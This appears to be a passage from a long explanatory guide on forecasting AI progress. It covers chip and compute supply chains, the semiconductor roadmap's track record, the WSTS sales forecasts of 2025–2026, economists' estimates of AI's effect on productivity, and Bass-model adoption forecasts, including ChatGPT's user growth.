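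A cognitive scientist who says that AI lacks some ability should name a test for it, how ordinary people score under the same conditions, and whether the machine may use notes, saved reasoning or code. The most revealing question is whether the scientist would accept that a system that passed the test had the ability. If not, the claim may still be good philosophy, but it can't help with a forecast. If so, the scientist can give a probability that some system will pass by a stated date, and someone can score that forecast. The record so far, however, suggests that an AI researcher is a better person to ask for that probability.

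A cognitive scientist or neuroscientist who says AI lacks some ability should also be asked what that lack would prevent. An AI agent that can't form long-term memories would be a poor colleague, but it could still settle a billing dispute if the phone company's database kept a record of every earlier call.

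## Forecasting the supply of chips and computing power

A forecast that AI will do something by a certain year usually assumes that someone will have enough compute to train and run the system. AI researchers can estimate how much compute is needed, but the supply depends on factories, building sites and power lines, and the people who understand those mostly work in other industries.

### From silicon to usable FLOP

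An AI accelerator, the kind of processor that does most AI work, begins in a factory that prints circuits onto a silicon disc called a wafer. Other factories make high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which supplies data fast enough to keep the processor running, and a packaging plant joins the two. A company then has to install, connect, cool and power thousands of accelerators in a data centre. Even then, they run below their advertised speed because they spend part of the time waiting for data or for one another.

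| Link | Who knows it | What they can see coming |
|---|---|---|
| Chip factories | Process engineers, makers of factory equipment | Machines on order for the next year or two |
| Memory | Memory makers, analysts who follow memory prices | Shortages, once prices and waiting times start to rise |
| Packaging | Packaging and test companies | New production lines |
| Data centres | Developers, construction firms | Sites with permits and financing |
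| Power | Utilities, grid planners | Connection requests, new power stations |
| Usable FLOP | Engineers who run large training jobs | The share of advertised speed they achieve |

(Which countries may buy the chips is a question about export controls, and so about governments.)

The last steps are arithmetic. Suppose a site has one gigawatt of power. Each accelerator, with its share of the cooling and other equipment, draws 1.5 kilowatts. It can do 10¹⁵ FLOP per second and achieves 35% of that:

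accelerators = 1,000,000 kW ÷ 1.5 kW ≈ 670,000  
FLOP in 90 days = 670,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.35 × 7.8 million seconds ≈ 1.8 × 10²⁷

The scarcest input limits the supply of computing power. If factories can make processors for 10 million accelerators but there is memory for only 7 million, packaging for 8 million and power for 9 million, only 7 million can be built and run. A better forecast of processor output would not change that estimate, and doubling memory output would raise the total only to 8 million, the limit set by packaging.

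Even if specialists in every link of the chip supply chain are confident about their own link, the whole chain may still fall short. If specialists in five links each give an 80% chance that their link will support some level of compute, and the links are independent, the chance that all five will is 33%. The links aren't independent, because strong demand leads companies to expand all of them at once, so 33% is probably too low, but it's a better starting point than 80%.

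### How the chip industry's roadmaps did

The chip industry has published detailed plans for its own technology since the early 1990s, so it is possible to check how its engineers did. In November 1992 about 200 people from American companies, universities and government met in Texas to plan the next 15 years. Spencer and Seidel (2004), in *International Technology Roadmaps*, reproduce the resulting table. The smallest features on a chip were to shrink from 0.5 micron in 1992 to 0.10 micron in 2007. (A micron is a thousandth of a millimetre, or 1,000 nanometres.)

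The roadmap's planners were too cautious. By 2001 they planned on 65 nanometres for 2007, according to slides by Kahng (2002), a chip designer who worked on the roadmap, and manufacturers roughly met that figure. About 2.4 times as many features fit in a given area at 65 nanometres as at 100, though the two figures don't measure quite the same thing.

The 1992 plan assumed a new generation of chips every three years. When the group updated it in 1994, many experts doubted that even this pace could last, but they couldn't agree on what a slowdown would look like, so the planners assumed none. Gargini's *The 2002 International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors (ITRS)* reports that manufacturers then sped up to a new generation every two years. In 1998, engineers from Europe, Japan, Korea and Taiwan joined the Americans to write the international version, the ITRS.

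Other forecasts did much worse:

| Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|
| 1992: 0.10-micron features in 2007 | About 0.065 micron |
| 2002: 30 GHz processors by 2010 (Intel) | Less than 8 GHz even in 2014 |
| 2005: clock frequency up about 17% a year | Growth nearly stopped |
| 2005: production on 450 mm wafers in 2012 | Manufacturers stayed with 300 mm |
| 2005: extreme ultraviolet light the most probable way to print 32 and 22 nm half-pitch | Not ready, so manufacturers stretched the older method |
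| 2007: new insulating material in transistors in 2008 | Intel began in 2007 |

The engineers forecast well how small chip features would get but forecast badly which methods would be used, probably in part because there were several ways to make features smaller. ITRS's *Executive Summary* (2005) favoured extreme ultraviolet light, which has a much shorter wavelength than the light factories were using. When the light sources turned out to be too weak, manufacturers printed each pattern in two or more passes with the old light, which cost more but worked.

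Larger wafers failed for financial reasons. The 2005 edition estimated that the change would cost at least several tens of billions of dollars and warned that wafer makers were already behind schedule. ITRS's *Executive Summary* (2007) reported that they were several years behind. In Semiconductor Engineering's *Favorite Forecast Fallacies* (2014), industry panelists pointed out that 80% of a wafer's cost came from tools that process it by area, so a bigger wafer would save little.

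### Why engineers missed the end of faster clocks

A processor's clock frequency is the number of steps it takes per second, measured in billions (gigahertz, GHz). The 2005 roadmap projected that it would grow about 17% a year until 2022, and the 2007 edition cut that to about 8%. Even 8% was too high. Intel released a 3.8 GHz processor in November 2004. Ten years of growth from there would have given about 18 GHz at 17% a year, or about 8 GHz at 8%, but Semiconductor Engineering noted that almost ten years later standard processors had not reached twice 3.8 GHz.

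The physics was already in textbooks. The heat from a transistor as it switches is proportional to

capacitance × voltage² × frequency

where capacitance is the amount of charge it has to move for each volt. Suppose engineers make a transistor 1.4 times smaller in each direction and run it 1.4 times faster. Its capacitance falls by a factor of 1.4. If they also cut the voltage by 1.4, each transistor gives off half as much heat, and since twice as many now fit in the same area, the chip gets no hotter. If they can't cut the voltage, each transistor gives off as much heat as before, and the heat per unit of area doubles with every generation.

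Voltage couldn't keep falling, because a transistor that switches on at a lower voltage also leaks more current when it is off. Robert Dennard and his colleagues at IBM noted this exception in the 1974 paper that set out the scaling rules. In 1995 Dennard and two co-authors judged that leakage would stay manageable until 2004, the year Intel reached 3.8 GHz, though their guidelines stopped at 2004, so the match may be luck. In 1999 Fred Pollack, who ran Intel's microprocessor research, showed a chart that compared the heat density of processors with that of a nuclear reactor, a rocket nozzle and the surface of the sun.

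Three years later Pat Gelsinger, Intel's chief technology officer, predicted clock speeds of 30 GHz by 2010. Intel's fastest processors ran at about 2.4 GHz at the time of his prediction, and clock speeds had been doubling roughly every 18 months, which would have taken them to nearly 100 GHz by 2010. He had allowed for a slowdown, but his forecast was still about eight times too high.

Engineers could see the obstacle, but they couldn't tell whether someone would find a way around it, as someone usually had before. The 1999 roadmap warned of a "Red Brick Wall" by 2005, a point beyond which nobody knew how to manufacture smaller chips. The 2001 edition put the wall earlier, in 2003, but features kept shrinking. After a few such warnings, it would have been easy to discount one about heat.

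The forecast also depended on two groups of specialists. One projected that individual transistors would get about 17% faster each year, and until 2005 the roadmap applied the same rate to whole processors. ITRS's *Design* (2007) explains that the other group, the chip designers, was responsible for the models of clock frequency and power. In 2007 the designers lowered the growth rate for processors to keep a chip within about 200 watts, the most they thought customers could afford to cool. The transistor group kept its 17% target. That target may have been right for transistors, but transistor speed alone did not determine how fast a processor would run.

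Total computing power per chip kept growing after clock speeds stalled, because designers put more processors side by side on each chip. This suits AI, whose computations are largely multiplications that a chip can do at the same time. An AI forecaster who asked about FLOP per second in 2005 would have been misled far less than one who asked about clock speed.

### A plan that helps itself come true

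The 2001 *International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors* says in its opening that it "predicts the main trends" for the next 15 years. The 2013 edition describes the roadmap as "not so much a forecasting exercise" as a way to show where research should focus. The roadmap's numbers were targets, although readers often took them for forecasts.

Publishing a target can help bring it about. To print smaller features, a factory needs new exposure machines, masks, light-sensitive coatings and measuring instruments, which different companies make and which must all be ready at about the same time. If those companies work to the same date, each can invest without worrying that the others won't be ready. Spencer and Seidel report that the US government used the roadmap to help set its research priorities and that SEMATECH, an industry consortium, adopted it as its strategic plan. The 2013 editors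 accepted that the roadmap was to some extent a self-fulfilling prophecy, because companies used it to compare themselves with one another. A company that wanted to beat its rivals would aim to reach the targets early, which may be part of why the industry did.

So a met target shows that the industry cooperated and spent the money, but it is weaker evidence of its engineers' foresight. The roadmap's colour code was more useful for forecasting than its dates. Engineers left a number white if factories could already achieve it, marked it yellow if they knew how it could be done, and marked it red if nobody knew of a solution. The 2013 editors warned that it would be a serious mistake to treat the red numbers as certain to be achieved, but thought the ones with known solutions could reasonably guide forecasts. Anyone commissioning a forecast can ask an engineer to colour her own numbers in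 the same way.

### The sales forecast that doubled in a year

World Semiconductor Trade Statistics (WSTS), a non-profit organisation of chip companies, collects the industry's monthly sales figures and publishes a forecast twice a year. Between forecasts it updates the figures every August. This is what it expected for 2026:

| Published | Total sales in 2026 | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | $800 billion | – |
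| December 2025 | $975 billion | $295 billion |
| June 2026 | $1,511 billion | $804 billion |
| August 2026 | $1,655 billion | about $925 billion |
| December 2026 | $1,803 billion | $1,023 billion |

WSTS's *Global Semiconductor Market show continued growth in Q2 2025* (2025) explains that staff produced the August figures by replacing the second-quarter estimate with actual sales and keeping the spring growth rates for later quarters. The $800 billion therefore mostly reflected opinion from the spring. A year later, WSTS's *Global Semiconductor Market records exceptional growth in Q2 2026* (2026) described the spring forecast as "largely confirmed", although the same update raised it by $144 billion.

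The latest figure was published on 1 December 2026, so it is still partly a forecast. With a month of 2025 left, WSTS's *Global Semiconductor Market Approaches USD 1 Trillion in 2026* (2025) put that year's semiconductor sales at $772 billion, and they came to $796 billion. A similar percentage error in the latest figure would be more than $50 billion.

Other analysts' forecasts were no better. TechInsights' *McClean Report January 2026* (2026) forecast sales just above $1 trillion. In July, Huang (2026) wrote in *AI supercycle could drive semiconductor market beyond US$2 trillion by 2030* that sales could pass $2 trillion by 2030, but WSTS now expects them to reach $2.6 trillion in 2027. These forecasters follow much the same sales data, so their agreement was weak evidence that they were right.

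Errors this large are unusual. In spring 2024, WSTS (2024) forecast sales of $611 billion for that year, and actual sales were about 3% higher. The forecast in WSTS's *Global Semiconductor Market Surges Beyond USD 1.5 Trillion in 2026* (2026), published in spring 2026, is already 16% below its latest figure.

Most of the error came from memory chips. Between December 2025 and December 2026, the forecast for 2026 rose by $828 billion. Memory accounted for 88% of that increase, and logic chips, the category that includes AI accelerators, accounted for 9%. The December 2025 forecast for logic chips was therefore fairly close, at $391 billion against a latest estimate of $464 billion.

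### Memory revenue without much more memory

Libnanews' *WSTS prévoit 2 600 milliards de dollars de ventes en 2027* (2026), a Lebanese news report on the December forecast, says memory sales will rise 345% in 2026, to about 4.4 times their 2025 level. WSTS attributes the rise both to demand for memory in AI data centres and to higher average prices, but its table doesn't forecast chip shipments. Because revenue is quantity multiplied by price, 20% growth in shipments would mean prices rose to about 3.7 times their old level, and 50% growth would mean they roughly tripled.

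Equipment spending suggests that most of the rise in memory makers' revenue came from higher prices. SEMI (2026), the trade association for chip manufacturing, forecast in July that sales of equipment for making the two main kinds of memory would rise by 39% and 31% in 2026, to a total of about $53 billion. Memory makers' revenue is set to grow by $793 billion. New equipment adds to a large stock of existing machines and takes time to install, so it can't have quadrupled output within the year.

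Memory is a commodity whose supply is fixed in the short term, because building a factory takes years. When AI companies suddenly want more memory than existing factories can make, buyers bid up the price. The price is also hard to forecast, because a small error in estimating the balance between supply and demand can produce a very large error in the predicted price.

Memory revenue can even rise while the amount of compute that companies buy falls. Suppose a server costs $300,000, including $40,000 for memory, and a company has $3 billion to spend. It can buy 10,000 servers. If the price of memory triples, each server costs $380,000 and the company can buy only about 7,900. Memory makers' revenue would go up, but the company would get about a fifth less compute. Shipments are therefore more useful than revenue for forecasting compute. Some analysts separate shipments from prices, and TechInsights'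 *Semiconductor Forecast Q4 2025 Update* (2025) describes reports that give both.

### Power, and which link is tightest

Two widely used projections for 2030 start from power and compute rather than sales. In August 2024 the research institute Epoch AI estimated that developers could train a model with about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP by 2030, roughly 10,000 times its estimate for GPT-4. It calculated separate limits for power, chip production, training data and delays in moving data between chips, and found that power had the lowest limit. In April 2025 the International Energy Agency projected that the world's data centres would use about 945 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2030, up from about 415 in 2024. Anyone planning with these figures should check them against the organisations' current editions.

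Neither has resolved, but they can be compared. An annual total of 945 terawatt-hours is an average of about 108 gigawatts. With the accelerators in the example above, a 90-day run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would need about 110 gigawatts, roughly the same as that average for all the world's data centres. So Epoch's figure depends on chips becoming much more efficient and runs lasting longer. Whether that will happen is a question for chip designers and AI developers, not power planners. Epoch's estimate is also an upper limit on what would be possible, and doesn't predict that a company would pay for such a run.

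At the end of 2026, both prices and waiting times suggest that memory is the most constrained part of the supply chain. ETN's *Sirumarkkina kasvaa, mutta toimitusajat pitenevät* (2026), a Finnish report on figures from the distributor Avnet Silica, gives waiting times of at least 26 weeks for the main types of memory. Waiting times for power transistors and power-management chips went from at least 16 weeks to at least 26 in one quarter.

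However, while chip shortages show up quickly in prices and waiting times, a power shortage may show up only as data centres that open late or never get built. Memory may also be a shorter-lived problem, since SEMI expects spending on equipment for DRAM, the main type of working memory, to grow another 27% in 2027 and 15% in 2028. Nikkei's account of the December forecast, summarised in 聯合新聞網's *全球半導體市場規模 明年衝2.59兆美元！WSTS大幅上修預測* (2026), names two other risks that fall outside engineers' expertise: tighter rules on data centres after the Democrats' gains in the American midterm elections, and trouble financing purchases of Nvidia chips.

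### Engineers, analysts, power planners or a trend line

When manufacturers can increase a quantity in several ways, as with features per chip, a trend line is a good default forecast for the next few years. The 1992 planners assumed that the trend of a new generation every three years would continue. That proved too slow, but the experts who doubted that the pace could last were further off. Before relying on a trend, a forecaster should ask an engineer what has to change every year for it to continue, and whether that change is still possible. For clock speed, that change was a fall in voltage, and an engineer could have said in 2002 that voltage could not fall much further.

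Engineers are also the right people to ask whether a particular method will work, but their estimates of when it will work need wide margins of error. Equipment makers are more useful for forecasting how many chips factories can make in the next year or two, because they know what their customers have ordered.

Market analysts are good at reporting what is scarce now. Their forecasts for the coming year are usually close, but the error for 2026 was far outside the usual range. A client who had planned on the December 2025 figure would have badly misjudged the cost of memory. It would be sensible to ask an analyst for a range and the price assumption behind it.

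Beyond about three years, forecasts of computing power depend increasingly on electricity and money. A utility planner can estimate how many gigawatts a region could connect by 2030 and what might delay it, but is less able to predict how much AI companies will want. The companies' spending plans are better evidence of that, though they have reasons to announce more than they will build.

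## Asking economists how fast AI will change the economy

Chips and data centres change the economy only when firms put them to use, and economists have long records of how slowly a technology can spread through firms and the economy, a process they call diffusion. The economists in the growth survey relied on this history when they forecast nearly normal growth despite expecting AI to improve greatly.

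### How long earlier technologies took

Comin and Hobijn (2010), in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, studied 15 technologies in 166 countries and found that countries adopted a technology an average of 45 years after its invention. They inferred adoption dates from how use grew. Growth is steep just after a country starts using a technology and then flattens, so a usage curve that is already fairly flat when records begin implies an early start. For steam and motor ships in the United States, the method gives an adoption date of 1813, 25 years after the country's first steamboat patent.

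Adoption lags vary widely. In Comin and Hobijn's 2008 draft, the average lag was 47 years, the median was 35 and the standard deviation was 39. Differences between technologies explained about twice as much of the variation as differences between countries. Lags were also shorter for newer technologies, by about 4.3 years for each decade later they were invented.

Fink, Menéndez and Raffo (2026), in *How Do New Technologies Diffuse*, extended the work to 31 technologies and found an average lag of 41 years. Some of their figures are:

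| Technology | Year of invention used | Average lag in years |
|---|---|---|
| Rail freight | 1825 | 75 |
| Electricity | 1882 | 49 |
| Electric cars | 1973 | 37 |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 |
| Internet | 1983 | 6 |
| 4G mobile networks | 2009 | 2 |

The lags in this table don't show that AI will spread in a few years. The 4G data include everyone who lives within range of a network, even people who don't use it. The lags also measure when a country begins to use a technology, not how long its firms then take to use it widely, which someone forecasting American growth needs to know.

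The lag also depends on the starting date. Fink and colleagues find a long lag for electric cars because they count from a 1973 General Motors prototype. AI has no agreed starting date. In *AI and Growth*, Aghion and Bunel (2024) count from the rise of machine learning in the 1990s, add the roughly 30 years that electricity took to raise productivity, and conclude that AI's effect should appear within a few years. Counting from the release of ChatGPT in 2022 would put the effect around 2052.

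### Why electric factories were slow to pay off

Around 1900, steam engines provided about 80% of the power for machinery in American factories, according to Devine (1983). Electric motors provided about 5%, and David (1990) found that they took roughly two more decades to reach half. By 1929, 45 years after a factory first used one, they provided 78%.

Much of the delay came from the buildings. In a steam-powered factory, a central shaft drove all the machines, so similar machines had to stand side by side along it. Factories that switched to electricity kept the shaft and the layout at first. Aghion and Bunel, drawing on David, explain that the gains came in the 1910s, once manufacturers could put a small motor in each machine and arrange the machines in the order of the work, which led to the assembly line. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*,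 attribute the acceleration of American manufacturing productivity after the First World War to this new kind of factory. Productivity growth sped up in 13 of the 14 major industry groups, as one would expect from a technology every industry could use.

David compared computers with electric power because computers had so far done little for productivity. He noted that an observer in 1900 was about as far in time from Edison's first power stations as his own readers were from the first microprocessors. American productivity growth then rose from 1.4% a year in 1984–1995 to 2.2% in 1996–2007, before falling to about 1%, according to Aghion and Bunel. The parallel held up well, but David didn't give a date, so nobody could have used it to predict that growth would pick up in 1996.

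### The productivity J-curve

Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2018), in *The Productivity J-Curve*, give a reason official statistics may miss the early benefits of a technology like AI. Firms have to redesign their work, train staff and write software before the technology pays off. National accounts record the wages firms pay for this work but leave out much of what it produces.

Suppose 100 workers produce 100 units of output a year, and their firm moves ten of them to reorganising its work around AI. Output falls to 90, so measured productivity drops by 10%, even though the ten workers are building something of value. Three years later they return to their old jobs and the firm produces 120 units. Measured productivity has risen by a third from its low point, but this exaggerates the improvement, because part of the output comes from the reorganisation, an asset that statisticians never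 counted. Over time, the error in measured productivity dips and then rises, tracing a J-shaped curve.

Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2021) use the stock market to estimate the hidden assets. If investors value a firm at much more than its recorded assets, some of the difference presumably reflects investments that don't appear in its accounts. Using this method, they calculate that counting the hidden investments tied to computer hardware and software would raise the level of American productivity at the end of 2017 by 15.9%.

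The method can count investments that don't exist, because a high share price can also come from monopoly profits or excitement about AI. The J-curve is also consistent with almost any disappointing statistic, so economists who use it to explain why AI's benefits aren't visible yet should be willing to say by what year they expect to see them.

### Acemoglu's calculation, one step at a time

In *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (Acemoglu, 2025), first circulated in 2024, the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu estimated how much AI would raise total factor productivity (TFP) over ten years. TFP is output relative to the labour and capital used to produce it, so it rises when an economy gets more from the same workers and machines. He relied on Hulten's theorem, which holds that a cost saving in one part of the economy raises total productivity in proportion to that part's share of the economy.

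It can be followed with $100 of GDP:

1. AI could substantially speed up tasks worth 19.9% of GDP, or $19.90.
2. Using it would be profitable for 23% of those tasks, which leaves $4.58.
3. Labour accounts for 57% of the value of these tasks, or $2.61.
4. AI saves 27% of that labour cost, or $0.70.

Acemoglu's inputs, as Aghion and Bunel report them, give a gain of about 0.7% over ten years, or 0.07 percentage points a year. Acemoglu's own headline figure is no more than 0.66%, which he cuts to 0.53% because the studies of cost savings looked mostly at tasks that are easy for AI.

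Aghion and Bunel put other numbers into the same formula:

| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Aghion and Bunel's range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of GDP in exposed tasks | 19.9% | 60% | 18.5–68% |
| Share of those where AI is profitable | 23% | 50% | 23–80% |
| Labour cost saved | 27% | 40% | 27–40% |
| Labour's share of the cost | 57% | 57% | 57% |
| TFP gain over ten years | 0.7% | 6.8% | 0.7–12.4% |
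| TFP gain per year (percentage points) | 0.07 | 0.68 | 0.07–1.24 |

Aghion and Bunel's central estimate of AI's effect on productivity growth is almost ten times Acemoglu's. Their figure for the share of tasks exposed to AI is 3.0 times his, their figure for the share of those tasks that would be profitable to automate is 2.2 times his, and their figure for the cost saving is 1.5 times his. They agree with him on labour's share, the one input that comes from ordinary economic statistics.

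### Where the decisive numbers come from

The 19.9% is from a 2023 study by Tyna Eloundou and colleagues, who judged which tasks language models of GPT-4's generation could speed up. The 60% is from a study that started from human abilities instead of tasks and didn't weight its results by GDP, so Aghion and Bunel had to assume that weighting wouldn't change the share much. Both figures are judgments about what AI can help with, not economic measurements like a wage or a price, and the models have improved a great deal since 2023.

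Estimating the profitable share is partly an economic question, because the share depends on wages and the cost of running AI. But the 23% comes from a study of computer vision, the use of AI to interpret images, at the prices of the time. Aghion and Bunel reach 50% by assuming that computing costs keep falling by 22% a year, the past rate found by one estimate. If costs fell by 50% a year, the share would be 80%. A chip specialist is better placed than an economist to choose between those rates.

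The 27% is the average of two experimental results. In one experiment, an AI assistant made customer-service staff 14% more productive, and in the other, professionals finished writing tasks about 40% faster. Aghion and Bunel add an experiment in which programmers gained 55.8%. For customer service, they use the gain after several months, about 25%. They say Acemoglu left out the programming result because the task was too narrowly defined. Economists know how to run and judge such experiments, but these results come from early versions of the technology.

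*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) shows how much a newer cost-saving figure can change the answer. In its experiments with consultants, data analysts and managers, each year of progress in AI models cut task time by about 8%. Projecting this forward, the paper assumes an average productivity gain of 175% over the decade. It keeps the 19.9% and the 57% but leaves out the profitability step. Multiplying the three numbers gives a gain of about 20%.

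That is too high, because the calculation treats a 175% productivity gain as a 175% cost saving, and savings cannot exceed 100%. A worker who is 2.75 times as productive does the same work for 64% less. Using 64%, the gain is about 7%, or somewhat more if firms buy more of the work as it gets cheaper. Applying Acemoglu's 23% reduces it to 1.7%.

The inputs also depend on one another. Jones and Tonetti point out that a firm switches a task from workers to machines when the two cost the same, so the switch brings no productivity growth. The gain comes later, as the machines improve faster than people do. Raising the profitable share from 23% to 50% adds many tasks on which firms have only just begun to save, so assuming the full 40% saving on all of them is generous.

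Economists who agree on the formula can also disagree about the period it should cover. Marginal Revolution's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), a blog post by an economist, objects that Acemoglu excludes gains from better science because they may take more than ten years. The post argues that if large gains arrive in years 10 to 15, his estimate is misleading even if it is literally right. Aghion and Bunel also leave out the automation of research, and say their estimate could be too low for that reason. They add that it could be too high, because a few large firms control the data and computing power that AI needs and may keep competitors out.

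### What the evidence shows so far

The best-known economic forecasts about AI haven't come due. Acemoglu's ten-year forecast runs to 2034. Brynjolfsson has a public bet with the economist Robert Gordon, a sceptic about new technology, that American productivity growth will average more than 1.8% a year from 2020 to the end of 2029. The bet will have a clear winner, but it won't show how much of the growth came from AI. Acemoglu's forecast will be even harder to score. Its inputs are easier to check than its result, because nobody can observe the American economy of 2034 without AI, and a difference of 0.07 percentage points a year would be too small to distinguish from revisions to the statistics.

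Firm adoption of AI is one thing economists can check, but the measure has changed. The US Census Bureau surveys businesses every two weeks. It originally asked whether a firm had used AI in producing goods or services, and the share answering yes rose from 3.7% in autumn 2023 to 9.7% in August 2025. In November 2025 it began asking about AI in any business function, such as marketing or accounting, and the share jumped to about 18%. Most of that jump came from the change in the question, so joining the two series overstates how fast adoption grew. A forecast that 15% of firms would use AI by the end of 2025 was therefore right or wrong depending on which question it referred to.

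On the new question the share went from 18% to 22% in eight months, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis in *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (2026). A straight line from there reaches half of all firms in 2031. Economists more often fit an S-shaped curve, which starts slowly, speeds up and levels off:

share at time t = ceiling ÷ (1 + e^−(a + bt))

Here a sets the starting point and b the speed. With a ceiling of 100%, the curve that fits the two Census figures passes 50% around the end of 2029. But the curve is fitted to only two points, and the ceiling is a guess. The share also counts a firm where one person drafts emails with a chatbot the same as a firm that has rebuilt its whole billing department around AI. The electrification figures measured how much of the machinery ran on electricity, a more demanding measure, so this evidence doesn't show that AI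 is spreading faster than electric motors did.

Software development better shows what happens after adoption. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI tools raised coding activity by as much as 180%, while software releases rose by only 30% and downloads didn't rise correspondingly. Suppose releasing software consists of coding and other work, such as deciding what to build, reviewing and testing. If coding was about 36% of the work, making it 2.8 times as fast and changing nothing else would raise releases by 30%. Even instantaneous coding would raise them by only 56%. The real relationship is surely more complicated, but a forecaster who had applied the 180% to the software industry's output would have greatly overestimated its growth.

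Effects on jobs are harder to interpret. A study by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, reviewed by Karger and colleagues, found a 13% relative fall in employment among 22–25-year-olds in the American occupations most exposed to AI. In August 2026 the same three economists estimated the gap at 19%. Humlum and Vestergaard found a similar decline in Denmark, but it wasn't linked to whether a worker's own employer had adopted AI. Something other than AI, such as weaker demand for new graduates, could explain part of the decline.

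### Can AI install itself?

People who expect much faster change argue that these precedents don't apply because AI, unlike an electric motor, could help reorganise the firms that adopt it. An AI agent might write the software that connects it to a company's records, test the connection and train the staff. The agent would then do much of the kind of reorganisation that took electrified factories decades and that produces the dip in the J-curve. AI also reaches customers over the internet, through computers that most firms already own. New firms could skip the reorganisation by building around AI from the start.

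This is a good argument against applying a 30-year lag mechanically. Economists reply that the slowest steps are often of another kind. *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand* (2026) distinguishes the tasks AI can do from the ones it actually takes over, and attributes the gap to checking its work, legal liability and fitting it into existing systems. AI may make it easier to fit into those systems, and it can help check work, but a faster model doesn't settle who pays when a bank's loan decision is wrong.

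Economists make a similar argument about research. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) summarises the economist Benjamin Jones's view that if some steps of research are hard to improve, they limit what AI can add to the rest. Aghion and Bunel give an example: AI can propose millions of new materials, but someone still has to make them and test them in a laboratory. But *Bridging Distant Ideas* also describes a recent growth model in which output can accelerate without limit despite such bottlenecks, if the automation of tasks advances fast enough.

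This disagreement depends on AI capability for only some bottlenecks. If a step needs a person because AI does it badly, an AI researcher can say whether that is likely to change. If it needs a person because a regulator, insurer or customer insists on one, better AI will help only indirectly. The software figures don't distinguish between the two, but someone who runs a development team probably could. At present the evidence favours the economists for established firms over the next few years. It is a much weaker guide to the 2030s, when AI may be able to do many of the steps that now hold it back.

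### What to ask, and what to supply

Economists are the right people to ask how a cost saving in one kind of work spreads through the economy, which steps will hold back the rest, and how to separate AI's effect on productivity or jobs from that of a recession or a change in how the statistics are compiled. They can also say how long comparable reorganisations took. It helps to ask what date they count from, and whether they count until a country starts using a technology, until half of firms have it, or until output rises.

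An economist should be given the judgments about AI instead of having to supply them. An AI researcher can list which tasks systems will probably do by 2030 and how reliably. A specialist in computing can estimate what they will cost, and a lawyer can say where the law will require a person. The economist can then work out growth under two or three sets of assumptions, as the growth survey did with its scenarios. If a client has only a finished forecast, the economist who made it can usually say what share of tasks she assumed and which study that figure came from. If the study is from 2023, she can rerun the calculation with a current figure.

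A client can test an economist's growth forecast by asking how it would change if the share of tasks exposed to AI tripled. In Acemoglu's formula, the gain would triple too. If her forecast barely changes, she is relying on a bottleneck that the formula leaves out, and the client should ask what it is and what would remove it.

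## Forecasting how fast people take up a new consumer technology

Firms often have to reorganise before they benefit from a technology, but a person with a phone can start using a chatbot in a minute. Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, reports that late in 2025 about 41% of American workers used generative AI (systems that produce text, images or sound on request) for their jobs, more than twice the share of firms that had adopted AI. Marketing scientists specialise in forecasting how fast individuals take up a product, and have worked on it since the 1960s.

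### The Bass model

Most of them start from a model that Frank Bass published in *A New Product Growth for Model Consumer Durables* (1969) and tested on sales of eleven products. It forecasts when people buy something for the first time. Some buy because of outside influence, such as advertising or news stories, and others because they imitate people who already have the product. The model has three unknowns: p for the strength of outside influence, q for the strength of imitation, and m for the number of people who will ever adopt. If N people have adopted so far, then

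new adopters per year = (p + q × N/m) × (m − N)

The first bracket is the chance that someone who hasn't adopted yet will do so in the coming year, and it grows as the product spreads. The second bracket is the number of people left, and it shrinks. Sales therefore rise, peak and fall. *Product Market Forecasting using the Bass Model*, a textbook chapter, sets out the equation and solves it for the share of the market reached by any date. The time of peak sales follows from the solution:

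years to peak = ln(q/p) ÷ (p + q)

Forecasters often use p = 0.03 and q = 0.38 as typical values. With these values, the rate of adoption peaks ln(q/p)/(p + q) = 6.2 years after launch. In a market of 100 people, three a year are adopting at launch and 11 a year at the peak, when 46 have already adopted.

The 6.2-year estimate depends heavily on p. *Product Adoption and Diffusion*, a set of teaching notes, gives a range of 0.0007 to 0.03 for the average p in published studies, so the 0.03 used above is at the top. If p is 0.0007 and q stays at 0.38, the peak comes after 16.5 years. The notes report an average of 16 years in developed countries, so a forecaster who uses the typical values without checking them may expect the peak a decade too early.

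### ChatGPT's growth and two wrong guesses

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 as a "research preview," and it passed a million users in five days. Karen Hao and Charlie Warzel wrote in *The Atlantic* a year later that staff had bet on how many people would use it in its first week, and that the highest guess was 100,000.

The company later erred in the other direction. The Next Web's *OpenAI hit its billion-user goal, just seven months late* (2026) reports that OpenAI had hoped for a billion weekly users by the end of 2025 and was only about to reach that number in late July 2026. The table combines that report with figures from Willison (2025), in *OpenAI DevDay 2025 live blog*, Digital Watch's *ChatGPT reaches 800 million weekly users as OpenAI’s value hits $500 billion* and CTV News:

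| Date | Weekly users | Average gain per month since the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | 100 million | – |
| End of March 2025 | 500 million | 24 million |
| August 2025 | 700 million | 50 million |
| October 2025 | Over 800 million | 50 million |
| Late February 2026 | 900 million | 21 million |
| Late July 2026 | Nearly 1 billion | 20 million |

A straight line between the October and February figures gives about 860 million users at the end of 2025. OpenAI's plan was therefore seven months too early but only about 16% too high. Which error matters depends on whether the client is planning for a date or a number of users.

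Someone may also quote 1.2 billion for September 2026. That number needs checking against OpenAI's own announcements, because it would mean a gain of about 100 million a month, five times the previous rate. A change in what OpenAI counts could explain the jump. When the company announced passing a billion, CTV News quoted it as saying that its "models" had reached more than a billion "active users", which could include people who never open ChatGPT.

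ChatGPT spread much faster than a forecaster would have expected from older technologies. Epoch AI's *After the ChatGPT Moment* measures how long electricity, telephones, microwave ovens and similar products took to spread through American households, and finds that the time had been falling for a century. Extending that trend to 2022 gives about 8 years for a new product to reach 10% of households and 10.5 years to reach 30%. By Epoch's estimate, 10% of Americans used ChatGPT every week after just under two years, and 30% did about six months later. The comparison is inexact because it sets households against individuals and leaves out products that never reached 70% of households, but these problems can't account for a fourfold difference.

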